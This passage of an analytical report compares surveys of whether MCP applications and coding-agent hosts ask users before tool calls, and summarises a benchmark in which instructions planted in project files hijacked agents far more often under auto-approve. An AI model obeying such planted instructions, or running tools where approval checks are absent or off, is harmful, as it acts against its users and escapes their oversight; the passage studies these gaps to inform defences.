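The estimate of how many questions users would be asked is also too low. The program doesn't flag a tool for its name if the name begins with a verb such as "get" or "list", so the harmless tools in this comparison are mostly ones that look dangerous. But an agent tidying a notebook mostly reads and searches. Most tools in Afsar's random draw had no hints, and a host that asks unless a tool is declared safe would ask about all of those. If the host also refused waivers from untrusted servers, it would ask about the reading tools those servers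 label as safe, too.

Users may also approve a bad call when prompted. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted commands. If users caught bad calls at the same rate, prompting in 55.3 more of every 100 pairs would stop the call in about 7.5 of them (13.6% of 55.3). This estimate is rough because it treats each pair as one unwanted call and because the testers were reviewing shell commands in an unfamiliar setting. Still, it suggests that the drop from 60.7% to 5.4% overstates how much harm the change would prevent.

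### Why other surveys give different numbers

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found a blocking approval step in 638 of 1,714 applications (37.2%). They searched GitHub for programs that connect to MCP servers and kept those with at least 10 stars. A language model then read up to 20 relevant files from each program and recorded whether the code contained such a step. When checked by hand, the model's labels were more than 96% accurate overall.

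In the sample of Yao and colleagues, eight of the 25 applications (32%) have a rule-based approval step by default. The two surveys have similar results but use different criteria. Majeed and colleagues count an application if the step exists anywhere in the files that the model read, even if a new user would have to turn it on. One of their examples is 5ire, a desktop assistant that can ask before each tool call. Yao and colleagues list 5ire as having no approval step by default. Both can be right if the step is off in a new installation.

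The result for SDKs depends heavily on whether a survey counts optional approval. None of the 16 SDKs asks for approval by default, but seven have an option for it. Counting those seven would raise the number of hosts with an approval step from eight to at least 15 of 41. The surveys also cover different populations. The larger one includes many small projects, and almost a third of its applications are developer tools or infrastructure that may have no user to ask.

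Majeed and colleagues also found that 77.2% of applications have a milder control, which lets the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and that 20.0% have neither these switches nor an approval step. A switch can keep `delete_note` away from the model entirely, but once the user enables the tool, the switch doesn't limit which notes the model deletes.

A survey of coding agents seems at first to contradict both studies. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rated ten security mechanisms in 40 coding-agent hosts, which it calls harnesses. It found that 30 of them have an auto-approve mode, which skips some or all confirmations, and that this mode is off by default in 26 of those. Controls it calls "MCP permissions" are active by default in 22 of the 29 hosts that have them. A reader could conclude that most coding agents ask before an MCP call.

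When auto-approve is off, a host still asks only about what it normally asks about, which may not include MCP tools. Zhu and colleagues rate auto-approve as off by default in Cline, Kilo Code and OpenCode, but Yao and colleagues found that all three run ordinary MCP calls without approval. Kilo Code does this because it prompts for these calls only in its plan and ask modes, not in its usual coding mode. According to its documentation, Cline's developer kit approves any tool that the developer hasn't listed in a policy. This may help explain the finding for Cline, though the editor extension may not behave the same way.

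"MCP permissions" also covers more than an approval step. It includes any control over which servers and tools the agent may use, so a list of permitted tools is enough to qualify. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues rate Gemini CLI's MCP permissions as something the user has to enable, yet Gemini CLI asks before every MCP call by default. The surveys do agree on Goose and OpenHands, where auto-approval is on by default.

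Zhu and colleagues then tested auto-approval in six of these hosts, using two coding tasks with instructions planted in the project files and related material. With auto-approve on, the attacks achieved 95.6% of the effects that the researchers checked for, compared with 29.2% with it off. Turning it off also reduced the share of checks that the agents met on the legitimate task, from 95.4% to 77.1%. A language model answered the approval requests in place of a user, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done.

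Results differed widely between hosts, which the averages don't show. When approval requests went to the reviewer, no attack succeeded in Qwen Code, but it passed only half of the checks on the legitimate task. Codex CLI passed 95.4% of them, but 81.7% of the attack effects occurred. The totals don't show whether Codex never requested approval for those actions or the reviewer approved them.
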